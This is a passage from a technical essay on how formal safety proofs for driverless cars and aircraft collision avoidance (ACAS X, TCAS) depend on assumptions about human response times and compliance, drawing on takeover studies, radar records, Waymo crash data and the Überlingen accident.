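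*Determinants of take-over time from automated driving*, from the Dutch road-safety institute SWOV, describes a meta-analysis, co-written by one of the institute's researchers, of 129 studies. According to Liang and colleagues, average take-over times in the meta-analysis ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds, with an overall mean of 2.72. Traffic density and drivers' age explain some of this spread. In one experiment in Liang and colleagues' review, young drivers with nothing else to do took an average of 2.58 seconds in light traffic and 3.52 in dense traffic. In another, drivers were reading when they received a non-urgent request to take over, and younger drivers took 3.61 seconds while older drivers took 4.33.

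Eriksson and Stanton (2017), in *Take-over time in highly automated vehicles*, studied non-emergency handovers. In a simulator, 26 drivers either monitored the system or read a newspaper until the car asked them to take over. They took between 1.9 and 25.7 seconds to do so, according to the University of Southampton's *‘Takeover time’ in driverless cars crucial to safety* (2017), and drivers reading a newspaper were slower and their times varied more. A driver who takes 25 seconds on a quiet motorway might respond much faster in an emergency. On the other hand, the requests came every 30 to 45 seconds, as The Engineer's *UK team flags importance of transition time for driverless cars* reports, so nobody had time to become absorbed in an article or forget that another request was coming.

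Drivers also respond more slowly when they have more time. In an experiment from 2013, they took an average of 2.10 seconds to respond when they had five seconds before reaching the hazard, and 2.89 seconds when they had seven. The two extra seconds left them only about 1.2 seconds more to act. A designer therefore cannot assume that response times measured under a short limit will stay the same under a longer one. Liang and colleagues add that drivers may mistake a very early request for a false alarm.

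A driver's first action does not make the car safe immediately. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 takeovers by 364 drivers on real roads, mostly without a request from the car. In 2,031 of these, the car was still closing in on the vehicle ahead when the automation switched off. In 78.5 per cent of those cases, the time to collision (how long the two vehicles would take to touch at their current speeds) reached a lower minimum in the five seconds after the switch-off than in the five seconds before. When drivers braked, the average time to collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the switch-off. At a closing speed of 5 m/s, the gap can shrink by another 6 metres in that time, and a safety proof would have to account for that distance.

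Wang and Zhou also found that drivers brake in response to looming, which is the closing speed divided by the remaining distance, so a fixed reaction time only roughly describes their braking. A proof could instead assume a response that depends on the situation, but it would need a limit on how far real drivers depart from that response. Given the actual movements of the vehicle ahead, Wang and Zhou's model predicted the gap to it over five seconds with a median error of 1.34 metres. That figure can't serve as the limit, because half of the errors were larger.

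### How many drivers would miss a fixed limit

Suppose a proof assumes that every driver responds within a fixed time, and real drivers respond like the older readers, whose times had a mean of 4.33 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.84 seconds. The number of drivers who are too slow also depends on the shape of the distribution, so the mean and standard deviation alone are not enough to calculate it.

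| Time limit | Too slow if times follow a normal distribution | Too slow if times follow a lognormal distribution | Highest share possible for any distribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 seconds | 7.3% | 8.3% | 32% |
| 10 seconds | 0.10% | 1.2% | 9.5% |
| 15 seconds | 1 in 300 million | 1 in 1,750 | 2.9% |

A normal distribution is the symmetrical bell curve. In a lognormal distribution, the logarithm of the time follows a bell curve, so the times have a long tail of slow responses. The last column uses Cantelli's inequality. For any distribution with mean μ and standard deviation σ, the share of times above a limit T > μ is at most σ²/(σ² + (T − μ)²).

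Experiments commonly use a limit of seven seconds, at which the normal and lognormal distributions give nearly the same share of drivers who are too slow, about one in 13. The distributions differ much more at ten seconds. If a fleet makes 10,000 requests a day, about 10 drivers a day miss the ten-second limit under the normal distribution and 120 under the lognormal. If the designer knows only the mean and the standard deviation, the number could be as high as 950. A proof that covers every distribution with that mean and standard deviation would have to use 950. To reduce the share of late drivers to one in a million, the limit would have to be 13 seconds for the normal distribution, 28 seconds for the lognormal, and about half an hour if the shape is unknown.

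Liang and colleagues find that takeover times are typically skewed towards slow responses, which favours a lognormal distribution over a normal one. The times in *ViE-Take*, a 2025 dataset, are normally distributed, but they measure how long drivers took to press a button on the steering wheel, which is simpler than steering or braking. Data from the middle of the distribution cannot settle which of the two is right, because the curves differ by one percentage point at seven seconds and by a factor of more than 100,000 at 15 seconds.

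The calculation may be too pessimistic for emergencies, because the older readers had no urgent reason to hurry. But it leaves out drivers who never respond. If one driver in 200 has fallen asleep, at least 0.5 per cent of requests go unanswered, no matter how long the limit is.

Current rules for automated lane keeping systems also give the driver ten seconds to respond to a request to take over. IOTA's *DfT concern over 10 second rule for all lane keeping systems* reports that if the driver has not responded by then, the car must slow down, switch on its hazard lights and eventually stop. The UK Government's *Revised monitoring and control tests and assessment of ALKS against those tests* notes that a car stopping in its lane is a risk to vehicles behind it. According to IOTA, research results varied so much that Britain's Department for Transport questioned whether ten seconds is enough.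 Drivers who were using a phone took over faster than others, but they may not have understood what the situation required. In a proof that used only response time, they would count as the best drivers.

The limit also assumes that the car requests a takeover early enough. *Research on Takeover Safety of Intelligent Vehicles Based on Accident Scenarios* describes tests of two real cars in situations their lane-keeping systems could not handle. The cars requested a takeover only 0.56 and 0.47 seconds before leaving the lane. Hardly any drivers in the studies above could have responded in time unless they had noticed the problem before the request.

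### What small samples can show

If one driver in 100 would miss a time limit, a random sample of 26 drivers has a 77 per cent chance of containing no such driver. Even if all 26 respond in time, the true share of late drivers could be as high as 11 per cent, at the usual 95 per cent confidence level. As a rule of thumb, if none of n drivers misses the limit, the upper bound is about 3/n. To show that fewer than one driver in 1,000 would miss it, researchers would need to test about 3,000 drivers and find no late responses.

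Testing the same people repeatedly gives less evidence than testing the same number of different people. Dinparastdjadid (2020), in *Modeling Drivers’ Takeover from Conditional Automation*, analysed data from 76 drivers in an advanced simulator. They answered trivia questions on a tablet until the car signalled them to take over, three, six or nine seconds before a hazard such as a stopped car or a pedestrian. The analysis used 648 responses, the slowest of which took 6.47 seconds. If these came from 648 independent drivers, the upper bound on the share who would miss a seven-second limit would be below 0.5 per cent. But if each person is consistently fast or slow, the sample is closer to 76 independent observations, and the bound rises to 3.9 per cent.

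People differ consistently to some extent. *Highly automated driving* finds that working memory was the most important factor in whether drivers avoided a collision during a takeover, followed by hand-eye coordination and driving experience. An average can hide such differences. If 5 per cent of drivers miss one request in five and the rest never miss any, the average miss rate is only 1 per cent, but the cars of that 5 per cent are far less safe than a proof based on the average suggests.

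Researchers may also remove the slowest responses before the analysis starts. Dinparastdjadid began with 764 responses and removed those in which the driver had acted before the request, those faster than 0.15 seconds and those slower than 12 seconds, leaving the 648. This is reasonable in a study of how people react to an alarm, but the responses slower than 12 seconds matter most for a safety proof. If only eight of the 116 removed responses were that slow, they would make up 1 per cent of the original data. None of the remaining responses took between 6.47 and 12 seconds, so the very slow ones seem to form a separate group, perhaps of drivers who did not react to the request at all. A curve fitted to the other responses would not predict them.

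Dinparastdjadid argues that safety depends on this tail, and gives a hypothetical example. Drivers have five seconds to respond, and a new alarm cuts their average response time from six seconds to four. If the alarm speeds everyone up equally, 99 per cent respond in time. If it mainly helps drivers who are already quick, a quarter of all drivers may still crash. In the simulator, the gap between the mean response time and the 85th percentile, which still excludes the slowest 15 per cent of drivers, ranged from 0.14 to 1.76 seconds depending on the situation.

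### Simulators and volunteers

Liang and colleagues compare the literature, which relies heavily on simulators, with 1,143 takeovers in real cars from four manufacturers. The average takeover time was 2.72 seconds in the literature and 1.14 seconds in the real cars. The simulators themselves may not explain the difference, because drivers who test a manufacturer's prototypes are trained and paid to watch the road, whereas participants in simulators often have a newspaper or tablet to distract them.

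The participants are not a random sample of drivers either. In Dinparastdjadid's study, they were 18 to 61 years old, drove at least 2,000 miles a year and had passed a health screening. Three other people were excluded because they did not engage with the trivia questions, which made the remaining sample more distracted. In a 2019 simulator study of where drivers look, all 24 participants were between 18 and 21.

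Studying drivers on real roads solves only some of these problems. Wang and Zhou's recordings come partly from users of the driver-assistance program OpenPilot who contributed their own drives, and who may know much more about their cars than the average buyer. Encouragingly, in takeovers that involved braking or steering, 65.6 per cent of drivers acted before the automation switched off. But each recording is built around a moment when it switched off, so a case in which a driver overlooked a hazard while the automation stayed on would not count as a takeover.

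### Whether supervisors keep watching

Drivers vary randomly, and a designer can allow for this with a wider bound. If ten seconds is too short for some drivers, the proof can assume 15. If F(T) is the share of people who respond within time T, random variation leaves F fixed, and the designer only has to find a T for which 1 − F(T) is small enough. Adaptation is a change in behaviour that the machine itself causes, so it makes F depend on the design as well, and a measurement made with one version of the machine may be wrong for the next.

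Automation complacency is an adaptation of this kind. A supervisor who has watched a machine work well for a long time checks it less often. Dinparastdjadid explains this with a theory in which the brain constantly predicts what will happen next and looks for more information when it is uncertain. A driver who has only seen the automation succeed becomes confident that it will keep her safe, so she sees little reason to monitor the road.

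Improving the machine may therefore achieve less than its designer expects. If the machine makes a dangerous mistake once every 1,000 kilometres and its supervisor misses 1 per cent of them, one mistake goes uncorrected every 100,000 kilometres. If the designer makes the machine ten times as reliable but the supervisor starts to miss 10 per cent, the rate of uncorrected mistakes stays the same. A proof that still used the 1 per cent figure would wrongly show a tenfold improvement.

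Automation bias, a related problem, is the tendency to rely on what a machine indicates instead of checking other evidence. For example, a driver may assume the road is clear because the car has given no warning, or a doctor may accept a computer's suggested diagnosis even though the scan contradicts it.

Vasta and Biondi (2025), in *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload, Visual Behavior and Engagement*, combined 41 experiments, 19 on roads and 22 in simulators, with 1,482 participants in total. They compared ordinary driving with level 2 automation, in which the car controls steering and speed. With the automation on, drivers were more likely to look away from the road and to do other things, such as use a phone. Their mental workload did not differ significantly.

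Two of the experiments show again why averages are not enough. One followed 19 drivers for up to a year. Their average glance away from the road was not longer with the automation on, but they looked away more often and their longest glance was longer. In the other, with ten drivers, the average total time with eyes off the road did not change, but the longest total occurred with the automation on. At 30 m/s, a car travels 60 metres during a two-second glance and 180 metres during a six-second one, so the longest glances matter most for a proof.

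The effect also seems to grow with time and experience. In one simulator study of 48 drivers, those using the automation became slower at detecting a test signal, but only after 40 minutes. In a study of 32 drivers on the road, only those already experienced with such systems did more unrelated tasks when the automation was on. But the evidence is mixed. In a project that collected data from two groups for at least a year, the 30 drivers in the first group were more likely to do visual or manual tasks when the automation was on, but the 120 in the second were not.

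Most of the experiments in the meta-analysis lasted less than three hours, far too short to show what happens after months without a failure. Researchers running takeover experiments also have to produce failures often enough to measure how drivers respond. Dinparastdjadid's drivers met ten hazards in a session of at most two hours, and each one reminded them to stay alert. If a real system failed once in 10,000 kilometres, 100 drivers would each have to travel about 10,000 kilometres, or 100 hours at motorway speed, to produce 100 failures. Even if they caught every failure, the true share of missed failures could still be as high as 3 per cent.

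### How people treat automated cars

Road users may adapt too, as Dalrymple and colleagues warned. In *Ready to bully automated vehicles on public roads?*, Liu, Du and colleagues (2020) used an eleven-item questionnaire to ask people in China and South Korea how they would behave towards automated vehicles. Participants reported a stronger intention to bully automated vehicles than to bully human drivers. Men, younger people and the Chinese participants reported stronger intentions to drive aggressively. However, a questionnaire measures what people say they would do, and it is easier to admit to bullying a machine than a person.

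*Is it OK to bully automated cars?* describes a follow-up survey in which 956 participants watched a video of a car that repeatedly braked in front of another. Some were told the victim was an automated car and others that it was a human driver. Participants judged the behaviour more acceptable and less immoral when told the victim was automated. If observers disapprove less, one social restraint on drivers who bully automated cars is weaker, although this survey did not measure anyone's driving either.

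The trick in the video would not invalidate an RSS proof of following distance, because the proof covers any braking up to b_max, whatever the motive. Reckless cut-ins are worse because the theorem does not cover them. If people cut in recklessly twice as often on automated cars as on human drivers, automated cars face twice as many of these situations without a guarantee.

Experiments closer to real behaviour give mixed results. In a web-based experiment with 36 drivers, those with an aggressive or moderate style were more likely to behave aggressively towards an automated car than towards a human driver. But when researchers made an ordinary car look driverless, pedestrians took about as long to decide whether to cross as they did with a conventional car. In another experiment, people gave way less often to an automated car that could communicate its intentions than to a conventional car.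 They gave way to automated cars more often after watching a negative video about such cars than after watching a positive one. An assumption about who gives way could therefore become false if the manufacturer adds a display or a crash is in the news.

### How often people leave the predicted area

The coverage of a prediction is the share of cases in which the person stays inside the predicted area. A case can be a single recorded position or everything recorded for one person, and the two can give very different results. Suppose researchers record 100 people at 100 moments each, and 1 per cent of the 10,000 positions lie outside the area. Coverage by position is then 99 per cent. Coverage by person is also 99 per cent if one person was outside the area the whole time, but it is zero if everyone was outside it once. The second result is much worse for a robot that has to get past each person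 safely.

The tests of walking people in driving and drone research are small by this standard. None of the 11 pedestrians in Koschi, Pek and colleagues' test left the predicted sets, but with so few people, the true share of pedestrians who would leave them could be as high as 24 per cent. Fisac and colleagues recorded only 16 people. The BMW drives near Munich included thousands of pedestrians, but the measurement errors prevent a reliable estimate of the rate there too.

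Conformal prediction gives a guarantee from such data without assuming any particular distribution. Researchers record how far each of n people strays from the predicted path and take the largest deviation as the bound. If the next person comes from the same population, each of the n + 1 people is equally likely to have the largest deviation, so the chance that the next person exceeds the bound is at most 1/(n + 1). This is about 8 per cent with 11 people and 0.1 per cent with 999. The figure is an average over all possible samples, so the chance can be higher for an unlucky sample.

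Suppose a robot arm in a workshop needs half a second to stop, and the proof assumes that nobody's hand moves faster than 2 m/s. The arm must then stop whenever a hand comes within one metre. If recordings show that some workers reach out at 2.4 m/s, the designer can extend the distance to 1.2 metres. This accounts for random variation in hand speed, but the arm will stop more often.

The extra stops may change how people work. Workers who learn that the arm always stops in time may start reaching past it to save a few seconds, especially if it keeps interrupting them. The next worker then no longer comes from the same population as the workers the researchers recorded, so the 1/(n + 1) guarantee does not apply. New recordings beside the installed robot would include the change, but only for that robot. A faster arm or a different stopping distance could change people's behaviour again, so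 the researchers would have to repeat the measurements.

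## What records of deployed systems show

Unlike experiments, records from systems in daily use cover real emergencies and people who have had years to get used to the machine. In aviation, such records can be used to directly test a proof's assumption about people. Researchers have proved under what conditions a machine's advice to a pilot is safe, assuming that she follows it promptly, and radar stations have recorded how promptly pilots follow such advice. For driverless cars, the main published statistics are crash counts, which provide much less evidence about whether an assumption holds.

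### When the advice of ACAS X is safe

The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) detects other aircraft that come dangerously close and issues a resolution advisory, which is an instruction to the pilot to, for example, climb, descend or level off. The US Federal Aviation Administration developed TCAS after a series of mid-air collisions, and later began work on a successor, ACAS X. Jeannin, Ghorbal and colleagues (2016), in *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for Safe Advisories*, proved conditions under which the advice of ACAS X prevents a near mid-air collision. They use the official definition, in which two aircraft come within 500 feet (about 150 metres) of each other horizontally and 100 feet (30 metres) vertically.

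ACAS X looks up its advice in a table of scores. Its designers computed the table in advance with a program that weighs the risk of a near collision against the nuisance of an alert. The table divides the possible encounters into more than 29 million regions, too many for a direct proof. Jeannin and colleagues instead worked out, independently of the table, where the other aircraft (the intruder) can be if a given advisory is to be safe. For an instruction to climb at 1,500 feet per minute (7.6 m/s), the derivation has four steps:

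1. For up to five seconds after the advisory, the pilot may do anything within a limit on vertical acceleration. In the worst case, she accelerates downwards.
2. After that, she must accelerate upwards at a quarter of gravity (g/4) or more until she is climbing at 1,500 feet per minute, and then climb at least that fast.
3. These rules determine a lowest possible path, and every path she may fly lies on or above it.
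4. The forbidden zone is a flat disc around her aircraft. If the intruder always stays below or to the side of this disc as it moves along the lowest path, no near collision can occur.

The theorem states that if every advisory meets the resulting condition, there will be no near collision, however many advisories follow one another. *Refactoring-as-Propositions* (2026), which reuses the proof, gives the simplest version as

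(init ∧ L) → [((advisory; ?L ∪ skip); acc; motion)\*] nocol.

L is the condition on the intruder's position. In each round, the system either issues a new advisory for which L holds or keeps the old one. The pilot then chooses an acceleration, and the aircraft move. The star means the round can repeat any number of times. The proof is by induction, like the one for the train, and covers every acceleration the advisory allows the pilot.

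Suppose two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude and will be within 500 feet of each other horizontally in 20 seconds. If one pilot flies level for the full five seconds and then climbs as the model requires, she will be about 336 feet above the other aircraft when they meet. If she accelerates downwards at g/6 during those five seconds and then makes the same climb, she will still be about 141 feet above it. But if she takes ten seconds to respond and then climbs at only 500 feet per minute, she will be just 79 feet above it, which is a near mid-air collision.

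The proof also assumes that the intruder flies in a straight line at a constant vertical speed. Jeannin and colleagues acknowledge that this weakens the guarantee. A later paper, *Formally Verified Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance Games in ACAS X* (2021), addresses this by modeling the encounter as a game in which each of the two aircraft makes its own decisions.

### Checking the table against the theorem

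The designers of ACAS X found the condition too strict when Jeannin and colleagues showed them the first results. ACAS X often begins with mild advice, such as "do not climb", and strengthens it only if the aircraft keep converging. The researchers therefore proved a second theorem for advice that is safe or that a later advisory can still make safe. The ACAS X specification gives the pilot three seconds to respond to a strengthened advisory, with an acceleration of at least g/3.

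They then checked the advice in version 13 of the table for all 648 billion encounters it lists, which took a cluster of 480 processor cores about eight days. With the longest delays and the widest range of accelerations they tried, the table's advice failed the second condition in 899 million encounters in which other advice would have passed. In a further 14 billion, no available advice passed. Not all of these cases are dangerous, because the conditions are stricter than necessary. Jeannin and colleagues call this a thorough test rather than a verification, because ACAS X also interpolates between the listed encounters and they did not check the interpolated values.

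In one example, following an ACAS X advisory causes a near collision. The pilot is climbing at 1,980 feet per minute, and the intruder is 600 feet higher, descending at 1,500 feet per minute. They will meet horizontally in 20 seconds. If both aircraft maintain their vertical speeds, they will pass about 560 feet apart vertically, because their altitudes cross while they are still far apart horizontally. But ACAS X issues an advisory not to climb. If the pilot levels off with a vertical acceleration of g/4 and no further advisory corrects the first, the separation shrinks to about 30 feet. The ACAS X team had found the same behaviour in simulations and was correcting it in a later version.

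### How pilots respond to TCAS

TCAS, like ACAS X, assumes that pilots wait five seconds after an advisory and then accelerate at a quarter of gravity. Kuchar and Drumm (2007), in *The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System*, compared this assumption with radar data from the Boston area. Between June 2005 and January 2006, a sensor recorded 1,725 resolution advisory events in roughly 200,000 flight hours. When the advisory was to climb, only 13 per cent of pilots began within five seconds and reached 1,500 feet per minute. Another 63 per cent manoeuvred in the right direction but too slowly or too weakly, and 24 per cent went the opposite way.

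European records look better, but how much better depends on the definition of compliance. In *The assessment of pilot compliance with TCAS RAs*, Michalski and Drozdowski (2022) used a year of radar data from the busiest part of European airspace, covering more than nine million flight hours. They analysed 1,176 first advisories that lasted at least eight seconds, and judged most of them by two methods. The strict method requires the aircraft to have reached the required vertical speed after eight seconds. This is slightly unfair, because a pilot in level flight who takes five seconds to respond and then accelerates at a quarter of gravity needs 8.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute. The second method requires only that the aircraft is changing its vertical speed as fast as the designers' model predicts, with some tolerance for radar errors.

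| Advisories | Followed | Too weak or too slow | No response | Opposite | Excessive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston, climb | 13% | 63% | not separated | 24% | not separated |
| Europe, all assessed types, strict method | 38% | 24% | not separated | 34% | 5% |
| Europe, all assessed types, designers' model | 55% | 31% | 9% | 1% | 4% |
| Europe, climb only, designers' model | 30% | 41% | 24% | 3% | 3% |

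The share of opposite responses falls from 34 to 1 per cent because the strict method is based on the direction of flight and the second on the change in vertical speed. Under the strict method, if an aircraft is still climbing eight seconds after a TCAS instruction to level off, its response counts as opposite, even if the pilot has begun to reduce the climb. This ambiguity helps to explain why earlier estimates varied so much. According to EUROCONTROL's *TCAS RA Survey*, estimates of the share of advisories that pilots did not follow ranged from 1 to 35 per cent.

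With either method, compliance with instructions to climb or descend is not much above a third. These instructions matter most for the comparison with the ACAS X proof because they require the pilot to start a new manoeuvre. Most advisories in the European data were instead instructions to level off, often issued shortly before the pilots would have done so anyway.

Extending the five-second delay in the theorem would not help much. Eight seconds after an advisory to climb, 35 of 148 pilots had not responded. Four seconds later, the advisory had ended for 13 of them, 20 had still not responded and two were manoeuvring in the opposite direction. Most of these pilots were not slow in the way that drivers in takeover experiments are. They may have decided not to act, or not noticed the advisory, and a longer delay in the model covers neither case.

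Some of the pilots who did not comply with TCAS advisories probably had good reasons. Kuchar and Drumm explain that in clear weather, controllers often let pilots keep their own distance from an aircraft they can see, for example when they approach parallel runways. TCAS cannot detect this arrangement and may still issue an advisory. If this explains the poor compliance, pilots should comply more at high altitudes, where they are less likely to see the other aircraft. But Michalski and Drozdowski found that above about 29,000 feet, 20 of 28 responses to instructions to climb were too weak by the strict method. Radar data cannot establish why pilots did not comply, because they show what the aircraft did and not what the pilot saw or thought.

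The second theorem relies on later advisories to correct earlier ones, and it depends on an assumption with even less support. By the strict method, pilots responded too weakly or in the opposite direction to 18 of the 29 second advisories that called for a stronger or reversed manoeuvre. The sample is small, but in these cases the first manoeuvre had already proved insufficient.

The proof also assumes that the system is switched on. During two weeks of the European recordings, 0.6 per cent of airline flights spent at least five minutes at higher altitudes in a mode that gives warnings but no instructions. According to the study, the crew had probably selected the wrong setting in most of these cases. On another 1.4 per cent of flights, TCAS was not working at all.

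### A good record with a false assumption

Kuchar and Drumm describe TCAS as extremely successful as a last resort, even with these responses. Most advisories concern aircraft that would have missed each other anyway, so a poor response usually has no consequences. Pilots and controllers also prevent collisions in ways that the theorem leaves out. The collision rate can therefore be low even though one of the theorem's assumptions is false for most instructions to climb.

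An average response rate can also hide a lower rate in dangerous encounters. Londner and Moss (2017), in *A Bayesian Network Model of Pilot Response to TCAS Resolution Advisories*, point out that simulations usually give pilots the same chance of responding in every encounter. That chance actually depends on the situation, so the simulations can underestimate the risk where pilots are unlikely to respond. For example, if pilots follow 90 per cent of advisories in harmless encounters and 30 per cent in dangerous ones, and one encounter in 100 is dangerous, they follow 89.4 per cent overall. A simulation using this average would predict about 11 failures to respond in 100 dangerous encounters, when the true number would be 70.

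After the Überlingen collision of 2002, European researchers identified ten collisions or near misses, including Überlingen, in which one aircraft flew against its advisory and TCAS did not reverse its instructions. Eurocontrol, the European air traffic organisation, estimated that this combination arose more than 50 times a year in Europe and could cause a mid-air collision about once every four years. It proposed that TCAS compare an aircraft's recent vertical movement with its advisory and stop predicting compliance if the two disagree. This check would be a runtime monitor for the assumption that pilots follow their advisories. TCAS can measure whether the aircraft is climbing, so it does not need data on why the pilot has not followed the advisory.

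Michalski and Drozdowski also looked at the vertical distance between aircraft in close encounters with an instruction to descend. The average was 407 feet when pilots followed the instruction (4 cases), 295 feet when they responded too weakly (12 cases), and 60 feet when they went the opposite way (2 cases). With so few cases, these averages are only weak evidence that following the instruction keeps aircraft farther apart.

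### Crash rates of driverless cars

Waymo, Alphabet's robotaxi company, publishes crash statistics for cars that drive without a person at the wheel. Its June 2026 analysis, quoted in CleanTechnica's *Waymo Shares Stunning Safety Update* (2026), covers more than 220 million miles in five areas through March 2026. Waymo compares its cars with human drivers in the same areas over the same period, using crash rates for surface streets as the benchmark.

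Waymo reports the percentage reduction in crashes and the number avoided, which together give the approximate number that occurred. The last column of the table is a rough 95 per cent confidence interval for the reduction, calculated from these numbers. The interval reflects chance variation in Waymo's crashes but not uncertainty in the human benchmark, so the real uncertainty is larger.

| Type of crash | Expected for human drivers | Waymo | Reduction | Rough interval |
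|---|---|---|---|---|
| Serious or fatal injury | 50 | 3 | 94% | 82–99% |
| Airbag deployment | 372 | 67 | 82% | 77–86% |
| Any injury | 862 | 155 | 82% | 79–85% |
| Injury to a pedestrian | 82 | 6 | 93% | 84–97% |
| Injury to a cyclist | 57 | 9 | 84% | 70–93% |
| Injury to a motorcyclist | 38 | 6 | 84% | 66–94% |

An earlier journal study by Waymo, *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates by Crash Type to Human Benchmarks*, covers 56.7 million miles up to January 2025. The largest reduction relative to the human benchmarks was in crashes with other vehicles at intersections. The rate of these crashes that injured someone was 96 per cent lower (confidence interval 87 to 99 per cent), and the rate of those that set off an airbag was 91 per cent lower (confidence interval 76 to 98 per cent).

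These differences are far too large to be due to chance. Waymo made the comparison itself, but it times its updates to match the crash reports that the US road safety regulator requires from companies. The benchmark includes drunk and exhausted drivers, so the figures do not show that the cars have the same advantage over a sober, attentive driver.

Waymo's 220 million miles are less than 1 per cent of the 30 billion that Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues considered necessary to assess the risk of death. Even if nobody had died, that distance would establish only, at 95 per cent confidence, that deaths occur less than once per 73 million miles. The software also changed over the several years in which those miles were driven.

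### Who hit whom

Waymo counts crashes "regardless of fault". This makes sense for passengers, who are hurt either way, but it makes the figures hard to compare with RSS, which is meant to guarantee only that the car won't be responsible for a crash. Suppose another vehicle ran into a Waymo car in 120 of the 155 crashes with injuries. At first sight, only the other 35 could count against such a guarantee. If the number were 20, up to 135 could, although the overall crash rate would be the same.

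The share of crashes in which someone else hit the automated car would be only a rough guide to whether the guarantee held, because under RSS a car that cuts in too closely is responsible even if the car behind then hits it. To test the guarantee, an investigator would have to reconstruct the distances and speeds before each crash and check whether the automated car made its proper response.

A simple calculation nevertheless suggests that Waymo's cars avoid most of the crashes that other people's mistakes would have caused. If exactly one driver is to blame for every crash between two vehicles, drivers are to blame, on average, for half of the crashes they are involved in. A car that never caused a crash, but that other drivers hit as often as they hit everyone else, would therefore have a crash rate 50 per cent lower than the average driver's. Waymo's rate of injury crashes with other vehicles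 at intersections was 96 per cent lower. Never causing a crash would not explain a difference that large unless Waymo's cars also encountered unusually careful drivers or unusually easy intersections. The basic RSS guarantee does not cover avoiding crashes that others would cause, though rule 5 requires it where possible.

### Broken assumptions that cause no crash

Crash counts leave out cases where someone breaks an assumption but no crash follows. If the car in front brakes harder than b_max while the automated car is following at twice the minimum distance, the theorem's assumption has failed, but crash statistics don't include the event. A test of RSS would have to count how often other road users exceed the assumed limits, and how often they do so when the automated car has little distance to spare.

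In test drives near Munich, Koschi and Althoff measured how often road users exceed limits that resemble those of RSS. About 0.03 per cent of motor vehicles appeared to exceed the acceleration limit. If, pessimistically, all these violations were real and one in 100 happened when the automated car had no distance to spare, the proof would fail in a way that matters for about one vehicle in 330,000. A car that encounters 1,000 vehicles a day would meet such a case about once a year, and a fleet of 1,000 such cars would meet about three a day. Most of these cases would still not end in a crash, because the proof's other assumptions are pessimistic.

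A regulator would also need to know how often drivers who follow too closely create a danger that the automated car cannot avoid. Aviation has better data on such questions because an aircraft's transponder reports each resolution advisory to the ground, even when nothing goes wrong. Automated cars' sensor logs could provide similar records, and would also capture how other drivers' behaviour changes as they get used to automated cars.

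### The fleet around the software

A crash rate depends on a company's whole operation, and the driving software is only one part of that. Technicians clean and calibrate the sensors, and managers decide where and in what weather the cars may drive. When Waymo's software cannot resolve a situation, it can send a question to remote staff, who view the camera images and answer or suggest a path. All of this may reduce crashes, but none of it appears in a proof about following distances. If the company halved its remote staff or cleaned the sensors less often, the crash rate could change, but the theorem would still be true.

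Remote staff are operators, so a proof of the whole service would need an assumption about them. If the car waits in a safe place until they answer, safety does not depend on how quickly they respond, just as an ETCS train's safety does not depend on a driver whom the on-board computer can override. If the software checks a suggested path for obstacles and can reject it, a wrong answer may only delay the car. But if an answer such as "the lane is open" can switch off a check, the proof must include the assumption that the person is right. A fleet-wide crash rate combines both kinds of case, and it may stay low because the software rarely requests answers that can switch off a check.

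The public evidence for Waymo's safety consists mainly of crash rates and an account of its safety reviews. Mobileye has published the rules and proofs of RSS. Neither company's published material proves the safety of a complete driving stack, which is all the software between the sensors and the brakes. Such a proof would need a limit on how often the neural networks fail to detect a pedestrian. A fleet's logs could provide a statistical estimate of that limit for the streets and conditions in which the cars have driven.

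## Accidents in which an assumption about people failed

Accident investigators can often use flight recorders, radar data and cameras to reconstruct, to the second, why a person did not act as a designer expected. Crash statistics rarely show this. Investigators' reports also describe the organisations that trained, equipped and supervised the people involved.

### Two instructions over Überlingen

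On the night of 1 July 2002, a Tupolev airliner on its way from Moscow to Barcelona and a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft on its way from Bergamo to Brussels collided near Überlingen in southern Germany. All 71 people on board died. Both aircraft had been cruising at about 36,000 feet on courses that crossed at right angles, and a single controller in Zurich was responsible for both. Both also carried TCAS, which coordinates its advice so that one aircraft climbs while the other descends. Germany's accident investigation bureau reconstructed the last minute in BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

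1. The controller noticed the conflict 43 seconds before the collision and told the Tupolev's crew to descend quickly.
2. Seven seconds later, just as the Tupolev's pilot began to descend, TCAS advised him to climb and advised the Boeing's pilot to descend. A co-pilot with no duties on the flight pointed out that TCAS said "climb". The captain replied that the controller was guiding them down.
3. The controller repeated his instruction 29 seconds before the collision. He added that the other traffic was on the Tupolev's right, although the Boeing was approaching from the left.
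4. The Boeing's crew reported their descent 13 seconds before the collision. The controller did not hear them, because another aircraft was calling him on a second frequency.
5. With eight seconds left, TCAS advised the Tupolev's crew to climb faster, but they continued to descend.

The Boeing's pilot started to follow the advice within the five seconds that TCAS allows, but the Tupolev's crew did the opposite of what TCAS advised. Eurocontrol simulations showed that the aircraft would have passed safely if both crews had followed TCAS. BFU also concluded that the controller's instruction, though late, would have prevented the collision if TCAS had not intervened. Either safeguard would have worked alone, but TCAS would work only if nobody told a pilot to do the opposite, and the controller was relying on the Boeing to stay at its altitude.

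The safety proof for ACAS X makes the assumption that failed here, that a pilot told to climb will not keep descending. Its model also leaves out the air traffic controller, who was the reason this crew did not comply. Even the Boeing's pilot, who reacted correctly in BFU's view, responded more slowly than the theorem allows. He began promptly but pushed the nose down with only about 0.1 g, and he took about 14 seconds to reach the required 1,500 feet per minute, longer than the 8.1 seconds the theorem allows.

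The Tupolev's crew had some grounds for trusting the controller. Their flight manual described air traffic control as the most important means of avoiding collisions, although the rules also prohibited manoeuvres against TCAS advice. International rules left the choice to the pilot's judgement. The crew had received TCAS training, but their simulators had no TCAS to practise with. BFU believes they would have followed TCAS if the controller had not spoken first. *Case study dhl 611 & bashkirskie avialinii 2937* (Albright, 2012) describes a similar conflict over Japan in January 2001, when two airliners nearly collided after a trainee controller gave one crew an instruction that contradicted TCAS.

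TCAS could already reverse its advice when a crew flew the wrong way, but only under strict conditions. At least nine seconds had to have passed since the first advisory, at least four had to remain, and the aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The two aircraft were descending at almost the same altitude as they converged, and did not meet these conditions. Eurocontrol found that a modification developed before the accident would have triggered a reversal, which would have separated the aircraft if the Boeing's crew had obeyed it. The designers had made reversals rare because they assumed that pilots would lose trust in TCAS if it reversed its advice often.

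### The pilot in Boeing's safety assessment

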